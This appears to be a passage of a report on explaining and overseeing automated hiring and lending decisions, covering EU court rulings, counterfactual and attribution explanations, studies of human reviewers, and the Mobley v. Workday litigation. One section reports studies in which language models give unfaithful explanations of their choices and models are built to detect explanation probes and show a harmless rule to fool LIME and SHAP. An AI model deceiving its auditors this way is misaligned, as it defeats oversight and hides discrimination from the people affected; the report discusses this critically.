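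Scoring companies used to have an easy way around both articles. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, could say that it only produced scores and that banks made the decisions, while a bank could say that it didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the scores. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-634/21 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could plausibly apply to a hiring vendor whose customers nearly always follow its scores.

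The second case, C-203/22, began when a mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by the company that is now Dun & Bradstreet Austria. She asked for an explanation, and an Austrian court found in 2019 that she hadn't been given a sufficient one. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to know, in terms she could understand, which of her data the check used and how. Giving her a formula wouldn't be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be.

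The court also held that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the applicant's. A country can't simply exempt trade secrets from disclosure. The ruling goes further than Colorado's new law, which lets vendors withhold trade secrets without anyone checking the claim.

The European right still has two practical weaknesses. The applicant has to ask for an explanation, and the employer can avoid Article 22 by having a person make the decision. The ICO's findings suggest that this person may contribute little to the decision.

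### One refusal, explained two ways

Suppose the woman with the gap also applies to a second employer that uses a similar tool. She scores 61, the cutoff is 68, and the gap lowered her score by 9 points.

The employer could tell her that she had "insufficient recent experience". That isn't quite false, but it would probably lead her to think she needs more time in a job. The employer could instead say that without a career gap of more than twelve months, she would have scored 70 and passed. This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have reversed the decision. If the software has misread a date and invented the gap, she can see the mistake immediately. If the gap is real, she can ask what caring for a parent has to do with the job.

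Some lenders send something close to the vague version. The sample forms in CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 1002* are still part of the lending rules, and they include a box for "temporary or irregular employment". A lender that lowers scores for gaps in employment could tick that box.

The main alternative to a counterfactual is feature attribution, which divides the score among the applicant's features by comparing each one with a reference. Here are her points next to two possible references.

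| | Her points | Average applicant | Average of those who barely passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | 34 | 28 | 30 |
| Experience | 24 | 15 | 16 |
| Certificates | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| Career gap | −9 | −1 | 0 |
| Total | 61 | 52 | 68 |

She falls short of the average applicant only on the gap. Compared with people who barely passed, she is furthest behind on certificates, by 10 points, and then on the gap, by 9. The CFPB commentary allows lenders to choose their reasons using either comparison, so two lenders with identical models could put different reasons at the top of the notice and both comply with the law. Neither comparison supports "insufficient recent experience", because she is above both averages on experience.

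A trained model usually doesn't list the points each feature contributes. Shapley values, which the popular attribution method SHAP estimates, measure how much the score changes when each feature is added, averaged over every order in which the features could be added. For example, a model might use only two features, an employment gap and experience. If the gap lowers the score by 9 points when it is added first and by 5 when it is added after experience, its Shapley value is the average, −7.

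Counterfactuals have a different problem, which is that there are usually several. Seven more points for certificates would also have got her through. Some researchers therefore look for recourse, meaning a change that the person can actually make:

minimise cost(a), subject to s(x + a) ≥ 68 and a ∈ A(x)

Here x is her application, s is the scoring rule, a is a change to the application, and A(x) is the set of changes open to her. Her gap is in the past, so A(x) doesn't include removing it. A program that looks for recourse would recommend another certificate and never mention the gap. This may be the most useful advice for her next application, but she also needs to know that the gap counted against her, because she might want to challenge that criterion.

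Even the advice could be out of date by the time she follows it, because a stronger pool could push the cutoff to 72.

### When explanations disagree or mislead

The disagreement in the table is common in practice. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) ran six explanation methods on models trained on four datasets, one of them about credit. The methods often identified different features as most important to the same decision. When asked how they chose between conflicting explanations, data scientists mostly described rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method.

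A language model can be asked for its reason in plain English, but the reason it gives may be false. Castleman and colleagues, as described earlier, found models giving false reasons for choosing between equal candidates. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) found something similar in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Newer models may do better, but a fluent reason is still weak evidence of what drove a score.

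A company can also choose explanations that make a discriminatory model look fair. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that decided entirely by race or sex, including one for credit. Attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP test a model on many slightly altered applications, which often look unlike real ones. The models detected these and applied a harmless rule to them, so the explanations often pointed to harmless features. In *Fairwashing* (2019), Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues searched for short lists of rules that matched most of a model's decisions but looked fairer than the model was.

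Few employers are likely to go to that much trouble, and they don't have to. In the worked case, the employer could truthfully mention certificates and leave out the gap. An auditor, unlike a rejected applicant, can catch all of these tricks by ignoring the explanations, changing one feature in real applications and scoring them again.

### Reasons that nobody can act on

Some applicants cannot make any realistic change that would get them accepted. In *Prediction without Preclusion*, Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) worked out every application that a person could reach through realistic changes, then checked whether a model would accept any of them. On consumer finance data, they found models that refused some people whatever they did. This can happen without anyone intending it when a model relies heavily on features that applicants cannot change, such as age or past defaults.

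Refusal notices commonly list the features with the highest attribution scores as the reasons for the decision. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024), Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues found that this practice can give people reasons they can't use to change the outcome. A borrower might pay down a debt because it appears on the notice, and be refused again.

Telling someone that nothing would have helped still saves them the effort of trying, and it shows the lender that its model permanently shuts some people out. The lender could then decide whether a ten-year-old default should count as much as it does.

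### Do people act on the reasons?

Studies that follow refused applicants to see what they do with their notices are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from a 2012 study by the Federal Trade Commission, which helped 1,001 Americans check their credit reports. About 26% found at least one potentially important error, and about 13% saw a credit score change after they disputed the errors. For 5%, the correction was large enough that they might have got better terms on a loan. However, these people had expert help, which most people who get a refusal notice don't have.

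The number of complaints is a poor guide. *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026) reports that the CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024. The bureau blames credit repair firms and social media influencers for abusing the system. A low count can also be misleading, as New York City's lack of complaints about hiring tools showed.

Giving reasons for a refusal probably encourages people to complain about errors, because people can easily recognise false statements about themselves. It seems less likely to prompt complaints about bad criteria. A person whose bank cites "length of residence" may assume that the bank has good reason to use it.

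### From one reason to a pattern

Even with a perfect explanation, the woman with the gap learns only about her own case. She can learn that she lost a place because of the deduction, but not that the deduction falls mainly on group B. To discover that, somebody has to collect and compare the reasons given to many applicants.

Suppose the invented employer told everyone it rejected about every deduction that had lowered their score. The deduction for long gaps would appear in about a third of the refusals sent to group B and under 3% of those sent to group A. This difference would be a strong lead, but no applicant could see it from their own refusal. Counterfactuals for the people with long gaps would then identify the roughly 126 who lost places because of the deduction.

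*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes automating this kind of check. The method replaces each applicant's protected characteristics and known proxies with those of the favoured group, scores the application again, and flags it if the decision changes. In a test on census data, which used high income as a stand-in for passing a screen, reviewing the 5% of decisions the method ranked highest found 55% of the people the proxies had harmed, while choosing whom to review by group found 6%. These results are partly circular, because the same rescoring both ranks the decisions and defines who counts as harmed. The method also checks only the proxies that someone has listed.

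The comparison is more practical in lending, where the reasons are already recorded. Lenders generally have to keep applications and notices for 25 months, and bank examiners can ask to see them. But US rules mostly forbid lenders from asking about race outside mortgage lending, so examiners would often have to infer it, which introduces errors.

The CFPB decided in August 2026 to stop publishing the text of consumers' complaints. Consumer advocates warn that this will make it harder for the public to see patterns of misconduct, according to Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*.

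### Secrecy, gaming and respect

Vendors object that explanations reveal their models. One explanation reveals very little, but a competitor could collect thousands, which might reveal most of a simple scoring rule. But the same collection would also expose the gap deduction's effect on group B. The European court's approach to trade secrets suggests a reasonable compromise, in which each applicant gets their own reasons and a regulator gets all of them.

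A second objection is that applicants will game the system. If the deduction for gaps became widely known, people could hide gaps by listing only the years of each job, and the deduction would fall on those who were honest or hadn't heard the advice. Gaming is a serious problem for fraud checks, where a lender has good grounds to keep some details private. The objection is weaker for most hiring criteria. The employer benefits if people respond to the reasons by gaining a skill the job needs, and a criterion they can defeat by reformatting a résumé probably wasn't measuring much.

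Some philosophers think people are owed reasons even if giving them exposes few bad criteria. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need to understand the rules applied to them to plan their lives and speak up for themselves, which she calls informed self-advocacy. Someone who keeps getting rejected without knowing why can do neither. They may blame their interview clothes or their age, or stop applying.

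One reply is that human recruiters have rarely given reasons either, and few people think that every unexplained rejection wrongs someone. But a recruiter who skims 300 résumés may not remember why one of them failed, and writing 300 honest letters would take days. The second employer's tool has already calculated the 9 points, so including them in the email would take almost no effort. The employer's remaining reasons for silence are mostly to avoid arguments and lawsuits, which is understandable but doesn't do much to justify not telling her why she was rejected.

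Respect also requires the explanation to be honest. If the employer tells her about the certificates but not the gap, she may spend months and a few hundred dollars on a course without learning that she lost points for the gap.

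## What human review catches and what it lets through

When the woman with the fourteen-month gap learns that she was rejected because of it, she might ask for a person to review her application. Many employers would reply that somebody already has. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. The ICO's findings suggest that much of this review is nominal.

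"Human review" covers three jobs. An approver checks each output before it takes effect, an appeals reviewer looks again at a refusal when the applicant complains, and a monitor watches the results of many decisions and can change the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight. It assigns fairness between groups to longer-term oversight, because it shows up only in aggregate data.

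### What each reviewer can see

Suppose the invented employer has 20 recruiters, who each read 50 of the 1,000 applications above the cutoff. They can notice that the software has credited someone with a qualification she lacks. But only 14 of the 1,000 applicants have a long career gap, so most recruiters will see one such person or none. Even if they also read the rejected applications, they would struggle to spot the deduction, because an applicant lowered from 85 points to 70 looks like anyone else with 70.

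Suppose 2% of the 9,000 rejected applicants appeal. About 28 of those 180 people, or 15%, will have long gaps, which is hardly more than their 14% share of all applicants. So even a reviewer who hears every appeal won't notice anything odd. The reviewer can easily correct a misread date, because the applicant will point it out. But only two or three of the 28 would have passed without the deduction, and a reviewer who regards it as company policy will refuse them again.

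The monitor can see that 1% of applicants with long gaps advance, compared with 11.5% of everyone else, and can remove the deduction for gaps. But they won't know that one applicant was caring for a parent, or that the software misread another's dates.

### Two experiments on following advice

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues analysed the choices of 528 people recruited online. Participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men with similarly good résumés, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Each participant did this once without AI and three times with simulated recommendations, which were balanced, moderately biased or completely biased. The moderate bias either matched the bias the researchers had measured in real language models or reversed it.

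Participants had to favour one group, since they were choosing three people from two pairs. These are the estimates for well-paid jobs:

| Simulated AI | Recommendations favouring white candidates | Participants' choices favouring white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased against them | 26% | 25% |
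| Completely biased towards them | 100% | 90% |
| Completely biased against them | 0% | 9% |

Following the AI's advice could have been a sensible way to break a tie rather than blind obedience, because the candidates were about equally good. The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment didn't test whether people would catch an obviously bad recommendation. Each participant also saw only one moderately biased recommendation, and nobody can detect a 74% tilt from a single case. The results are therefore strong evidence that people approving AI recommendations pass on a bias between similar candidates, but weaker evidence that they defer to the AI against their own judgment. The participants weren't professional recruiters, although those with hiring experience did not respond noticeably differently.

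*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study from the European Commission's research centre by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers first had members of the public add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The professionals then chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these people, and earned more if their choice performed well. Some decided alone, while others had advice from a model that favoured men and Germans or from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had, and warned those with the discriminatory one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

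Participants followed the discriminatory model as much as the fair one, but they didn't follow either very closely. Even when a model rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Participants who decided alone favoured women and Germans. Those with the fair model still favoured Germans but no longer favoured women. Those with the discriminatory model favoured men and Germans.

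Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice even when it would help. Most participants would have earned more by always following either model. Automation bias is the opposite, a tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. The two experiments may differ because the professionals could see differences in education, age and interview scores, while Wilson's participants had little besides the recommendation to tell candidates apart. In both experiments, biased advice pushed decisions toward the bias. Ignoring the advice wasn't much of a safeguard either, since professionals overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences.

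### Recruiters at work in Denmark

Evidence from real recruiting is more encouraging. Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, search a database of over 180,000 CVs for people to contact about each vacancy. In 2023 the company added a system that recommends 100 candidates, which recruiters can use or skip. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both*, analysed 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. Kaya works at Jobindex, so an insider helped measure and publish a disparity, about three years after the system came into use.

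The measure is an impact ratio, the selection rate for women divided by the rate for men. The pool is every CV available that month. Men are always the comparison group, so the ratio can exceed 1.

| How candidates were chosen | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| The system's top recommendations, with no human choice | 0.699 |
| Recruiters choosing from the recommendations | 0.791 |
| Recruiters searching by hand after skipping the recommendations | 0.813 |
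| Recruiters searching by hand after checking the recommendations | 0.876 |
| Everyone contacted when recruiters checked the recommendations | 0.854 |

Recruiters who chose from the system's list contacted a more balanced group than the system would have, but a slightly less balanced one than recruiters who searched by hand. The difference between the two groups of recruiters (0.791 and 0.813) is only slightly larger than the uncertainty in either figure, so it could be due to chance. Using the list and then searching by hand gave the best overall result.

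Recruiters decided which vacancies to use the list for, partly based on industry and difficulty, so 0.813 and 0.854 come from different sets of jobs. The pool also includes people with the wrong qualifications, so a month with many electrician vacancies could lower the ratio even if nobody discriminated. The fairest comparison is within the vacancies where recruiters checked the list. For those vacancies, the system's top recommendations had a ratio of 0.710, and the recruiters' choices from the list raised it to 0.791.

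Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and gender, so the recruiters probably didn't achieve this by deliberately balancing men and women. Kaya and Bogers suspect that closer attention helped. In the vacancies where recruiters checked the list, the ratio rose from 0.734 for candidates who appeared on their screens to 0.783 for those whose CVs they opened and 0.854 for those they contacted.

### Why reviewers miss things

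Many reviewers don't have time to check closely, or don't think they need to. For *Resume-ing Control* (2026), Surati, Bellini and Black interviewed 22 US recruiters who use generative AI, and most felt in control of their decisions. Yet one said she could "almost blindly" move applicants to an interview once an AI agent had approved them. Another saw no need to double-check the people her filter removed. Some recruiters also used AI to write interview questions and scoring guides and to summarise interviews, so they were checking the software against standards that software had written. The sample is small, and only 19 of the 560 people the researchers approached on LinkedIn took part, so the study can't show how common these habits are.

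A better tool may make reviewers less careful, which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua calls "falling asleep at the wheel." Kaya and Bogers cite his research, in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was good.

Employers can't fix automation bias just by warning reviewers about it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the bias has organisational causes as well as psychological and technical ones. They note that the Act requires the vendor to make reviewers aware of it, but the vendor doesn't set the reviewers' workload. They add that the bias is hard to prove in a particular case, because often nobody knows what the right decision would have been.

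A reviewer may also share the system's bias. If the invented employer's recruiters distrust career gaps, they will think the deduction is working well. Some recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed had responded to a flood of AI-polished résumés by relying more on gut feeling and "vibe checks", which could bring back biases they hoped software would remove.

### Attempts to improve review

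The best-supported remedy is to have reviewers judge an application before they see the score. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites experiments in which this improved decisions. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Explanations of the software's output often don't help, and can make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

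Before reading the résumés, some participants in Wilson and colleagues' study took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Choices that went against racial stereotypes rose by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The idea is promising enough to test again, but this evidence doesn't justify buying a training course.

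Some agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval each time a reviewer overrides the software. Green lists this requirement among the practices that still need evaluation. It creates a record that a monitor can study, but it also makes agreeing with the software easier than overriding it. An employer could avoid that by also asking for reasons in a random sample of agreements.

None of these measures helps applicants whom no reviewer sees. To help them, the employer has to show reviewers some of the people it rejected. In a random sample of 200 of the invented employer's 9,000 rejections, about 31 people would have long gaps, but only about three of those would have passed without the deduction. A sample from just below the cutoff would probably include more people like those three. The employer could mix these applications with some from just above the cutoff, hide the scores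 and ask recruiters to choose. If the recruiters regularly picked people with gaps whom the tool had rejected, the employer would have a reason to test the deduction.

### Does a reviewer make a bad system acceptable?

Green examined 41 laws, policies and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms, and argues that such rules can do harm. These rules rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, but most of the evidence suggests people can't do so reliably. They often override good advice and accept bad advice. In several US jurisdictions, judges who received risk scores treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

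If review doesn't work, a rule requiring it gives false reassurance, and agencies adopt systems they would otherwise have to fix or abandon. The rule also moves blame to front-line staff. After facial recognition software led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief and the vendors blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted the software was wrong 96% of the time. The hypothetical employer could likewise say that its recruiters made every decision, although they didn't choose the gap deduction and can't remove it.

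Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. A private employer has no electorate to approve its algorithm, but it could still test its reviewers before relying on them.

Defenders of human review reply that a person can correct individual errors and consider facts that the software doesn't have. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, argues from a case study of lending that human judgment is indispensable in ambiguous cases. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, connects oversight with accountability, empathy and preventing bias. Some evidence supports the defenders. Green cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The Danish recruiters also improved on their system's list.

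Green objects that appeals put the burden on people a decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to appeal. That is a reason to make appeals easier rather than abolish them, because an applicant with a misread date may have no other remedy. But appeals are a poor defence of the gap deduction, since the invented employer would still use it to turn away about 126 people in every round and leave them to appeal.

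### Figures that show whether review is real

An employer can keep three figures that make nominal review easier to detect.

| Figure | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate: the share of outputs that reviewers change | Almost none | The tool is accurate, or the cases are easy |
| Time per case | Too short to read the application | Some applicants lack a required licence, which takes seconds to check |
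| Share of appeals that succeed | Almost none | The first decisions were sound |

Time per case is the measure that is hardest to explain away. If the invented employer says that a person reviews all 9,000 rejections, and one recruiter spent a 40-hour week on them, each applicant got 16 seconds on average. Wilson's participants had about a minute for each qualified candidate and still followed the software. Averages can hide rushed reviews, so the employer should also report how many cases took less than, say, 30 seconds.

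The override rate, meaning how often reviewers reject the system's recommendation, is easy to misread. Official European and British guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that the decision is in effect automated, but a target for overrides would encourage reviewers to change good decisions. The employer should therefore check whether overrides were right and count them by group. If recruiters mostly reverse rejections of applicants from the group the system already favours, their review widens the gap between groups. The employer can also include test applications with deliberate errors, such as a false career gap, and record how many the reviewers catch.

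The share of appeals that succeed means little without the number of appeals, because a company that never tells applicants they can appeal may receive three a year and grant them all. The reasons appeals succeed also matter. If several people win because their employment gap had nothing to do with the job, the appeals reviewer should be able to refer the deduction for gaps to someone who can remove it and rescore everyone it affected, including those who never appealed.

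## Suing over hiring software

An applicant whose appeal fails can still sue. A court can order a company to hand over records, which few of the other checks can do. But the applicant has to know a fair amount before a case reaches the point where a court will order this.

Suppose the woman with the fourteen-month career gap belongs to a protected group, B. The hypothetical employer's tool doesn't use group membership, so she would need to bring a disparate impact claim, which doesn't require proof that anyone meant to discriminate.

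### What a disparate impact claim requires

The US Supreme Court established the doctrine of disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. A claim has four steps, and a rejected applicant usually lacks evidence at each step.

A rejected applicant who sues must first identify the practice that harmed her. A woman who lost points for a gap in her work history would name that deduction, but her rejection email doesn't mention it. Title VII lets her challenge the whole selection process as one practice if its parts can't be separated. That may help against a trained model whose features interact, but it helps less against a rule someone entered on a settings page, because an expert can separate that rule from the rest.

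Next she has to show a significant disparity and prove that the practice caused it. The employer holds the records she needs for both. The totals for each group would establish the disparity. Proving the cause is harder, because she needs the logs in order to show how rarely people with long gaps advance.

The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Missing evidence should hurt the employer only at this step, because it hires so few people with long employment gaps that it can hardly prove they do worse at the job. It might still produce a study based on managers' ratings, and the plaintiff would need an expert to explain the study's flaws.

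If the employer succeeds, she can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an alternative that would serve it as well with less impact. Ideally she would rerun the tool without the deduction and show that the people who gain places would do the job about as well as those who lose them, but she has neither the tool nor the data.

Age claims are easier for employers to defend against. Under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, an employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and applicants can't win by pointing to a better alternative.

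Applicants can demand evidence from the other side during discovery, when the parties exchange documents and question witnesses. To reach discovery, they generally have to survive a motion to dismiss by alleging facts that make their claim plausible.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression and a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and that every employer turned him down. He complained to the EEOC in June 2021, and the agency dismissed his charge in November 2022, according to *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (Mealey's, 2025).

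On 21 February 2023, Mobley sued Workday, not the employers. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a judge dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because it neither supported his claim that discrimination law covered Workday nor identified a specific practice that caused a disparity.

In his second attempt, he added that one employer had rejected him less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He said another had turned him down for a job whose requirements matched the contract work he was already doing there.

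This time, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the disparate impact claims proceed (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). Federal law counts "any agent" of an employer as an employer. Lin ruled that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate to it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. A company that sells spreadsheet software isn't an agent when an employer uses the software to sort workers by age, because the spreadsheet takes no part in the decision. Lin found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's software takes part in hiring decisions.

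Lin supported this with a hypothetical in which a vendor secretly builds a tool that screens out every graduate of historically Black colleges. The employers using it don't know, so they have no intent to discriminate, and unless the vendor is liable, nobody is. This is a good argument for vendor liability, but the vendor in it discriminates deliberately. Lin dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday had intended to discriminate, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects isn't the same as intending them.

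She also accepted that Mobley's long run of rejections, together with his other allegations, was enough to suggest a disparity. The run is weak statistical evidence, far from proof but a reasonable basis for discovery. Workday's customers made about one offer for every 13 applications in 2024. If hiring decisions were independent, someone with that chance at each job would have less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of being rejected 100 times in a row. For someone with a 2% chance at each job, the probability would be 13%, and many corporate jobs are that competitive.

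### From one applicant to 15,000

On 16 May 2025, Lin let Mobley invite others to join his age discrimination claim. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) limits the group to people aged 40 and over who had applied for jobs through Workday since 24 September 2020. Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened them without recommending them, and either passed that result to the employer or rejected them automatically. Workday argued that it doesn't recommend anyone. Lin replied that a "low" score from Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares an applicant's skills with the job posting, could count as a denied recommendation.

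Workday also warned that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period, so notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice." Members didn't have to show that they were qualified, because the injury they alleged was having to compete on unequal terms. They may need to show that they were qualified later to get damages.

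The standard for preliminary certification is low, and its only effect is to notify people of the case. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a law firm's guide, objects that the court gave more weight to the plaintiffs' claims about the products than to Workday's evidence. Lin had explained that if judges weighed evidence before discovery was complete, companies would have a reason to hold back documents until they had won.

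The applicants could prove their whole age case and still lose on appeal, because two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants, unlike employees, can't bring disparate impact claims under the age law. Lin disagreed in March 2026, as HR Dive (2026) reported. She later refused to let Workday appeal that question immediately, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

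On 22 June 2026, Lin widened the suit by holding that California's discrimination law can protect applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood add in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday can be directly liable under that law for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. Lin rejected a race claim by an Asian American plaintiff and a theory based on Workday's own hiring, because the plaintiffs didn't have the court's permission to add them.

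The same ruling revived a disability claim that closely resembles the invented example. Jill Hughes, a cancer survivor with asthma, alleges that Workday's tools penalise signs of illness such as medical leave and gaps in employment. Lin had dismissed the claim in March because it didn't explain how the software disadvantaged people with physical disabilities. The revised complaint offered an explanation, but nobody has shown that the tools work that way.

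### What the two sides dispute now

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings.

| Question | The applicants | Workday | The court so far |
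|---|---|---|---|
| Did the tools cause a disparity? | The AI learns from employers' existing staff and repeats their biases | The tools look only at qualifications, and the applicants' expert gave no opinion on causation | The claim is plausible, but there is no finding |
| Can anyone measure a disparity by age? | They sought the applicant data from Workday and its customers | Their expert didn't analyse age, because the data they obtained doesn't include it | It suggested using graduation years to identify older applicants, but wouldn't make Workday produce its customers' data |
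| Who rejected the applicants? | Employers handed screening to the software, and some rejections came within hours | Recruiters and managers decided, so a court would have to examine each job | The claim that employers delegated the decision is plausible, but there is no finding |

No court has found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone, or that Workday in fact acted as an employer's agent.

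Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. This could be true even if everyone who joined the lawsuit had passed the planned eligibility check. Under a plan from the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025), a third-party administrator would check whether each person had applied to an employer on a list of those that had used the AI features. Someone could pass by applying to a listed employer for a job where the feature was switched off.

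Workday also points to the applicants' own statements, which describe rejection or silence from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. If those figures are right, most of the employers the applicants complain about weren't using the AI. But the comparison is weak evidence about whether the AI did harm at the 112. People join a suit like this because employers rejected them, so their statements will describe many rejections whether or not the AI did harm. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants advanced at the same employers before and after they turned the feature on.

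Workday's point about recruiters is stronger but not decisive. Recruiters may read applications before rejecting them, or they may never open those with low scores. The experiments on human review suggest that even people who read the applications can follow a biased recommendation closely. Workday's best evidence would be records showing that recruiters regularly read applications with low scores and advanced those applicants.

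The three features in dispute may also be too different to judge together. Workday says that two companies built them and trained them on different data, and that each customer configures them. Workday built Candidate Skills Match itself. It got Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a job, and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters, when it bought HiredScore in 2024. Lin included those two in the age case in July 2025 and left Workday's objections for later.

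She is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Mills (2026) notes in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that if Workday wins, the 15,000 would have to pursue their claims individually. Most would probably give up, since an expert analysis of hiring software could easily cost more than one rejected applicant can recover.

### When the rule is explicit

*EEOC v. iTutorGroup* was much simpler. The company hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The EEOC alleged that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. In March 2020 the company rejected an applicant immediately after she gave her real date of birth. She applied again the next day with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details, and the company offered her an interview.

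She had run a matched-application test with a single pair. One pair is much stronger evidence about a fixed rule than about a human recruiter, who might change their mind overnight. Because the alleged rule explicitly used age and sex, this was a disparate treatment case, and the EEOC didn't need a statistical analysis of who advanced.

The EEOC sued in May 2022, and the company settled in August 2023 for $365,000 without admitting wrongdoing. The agency had identified more than 200 rejected applicants, so the average payment was at most about $1,800. An applicant had exposed the software's rule in March 2020, more than three years before the settlement.

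The woman with the gap could try something similar by listing only the years of each job. If she then passed, she would have good reason to suspect the gap. But an employer that discovered a false statement in her application could use it against her, and most applicants wouldn't know which detail to change.

In *Harper v. Sirius XM*, filed in federal court in Michigan in August 2025, a Black job seeker named Arshon Harper sued the radio company over its hiring. He says it rejected him for about 150 jobs and that its screening software, from the vendor iCIMS, used proxies for race. The court appears not to have ruled on whether the software discriminates. Because Harper sued one employer over its own hiring, he doesn't have to show that a vendor is an agent, and he should have fewer companies to ask for data. The suit against Eightfold rests on credit-reporting law, so it doesn't require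 proof of bias.

### The federal government steps back

The EEOC supported Mobley in 2024 by arguing that discrimination law could cover Workday. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to reduce or end their use of disparate impact. The EEOC has since given such cases low priority and removed its 2023 guidance on hiring algorithms from its website, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*. In September 2025 it told staff to close, by the end of the month, pending charges based solely on disparate impact and to give the people who filed them notices allowing them to sue. The CFPB has also removed disparate impact from its lending rule.

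Applicants can still sue privately under Title VII, but a notice of the right to sue doesn't replace an EEOC investigation. Applicants without evidence need that investigation because the agency can demand an employer's records before anyone files a lawsuit, at no cost to the applicant.

State law fills part of the gap. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups. Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims since 1 October 2026. Mills calls this the strictest employer-liability provision in any state, but it may change little, because employers already couldn't escape liability by handing hiring to someone else. The June ruling on California law could matter more. If it survives, people across the country could sue vendors based in California under state law, which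 a president can't weaken by telling federal agencies to stop enforcing it.

### Should the law punish effects without intent?

*Griggs* shows why the doctrine exists. For its better jobs, Duke Power required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general tests, and these rules kept out most Black workers. White employees hired before the rules were doing the same jobs well without diplomas. The rules had no demonstrated connection to the work, so the Supreme Court didn't need to decide why the company had adopted them.

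This argument is stronger when software learns its own criteria. If Amazon had used the recruiting model it abandoned, a law that covered only intentional discrimination would have done little about the model's bias. Even an employer that discovered such a bias and kept the model might escape liability.

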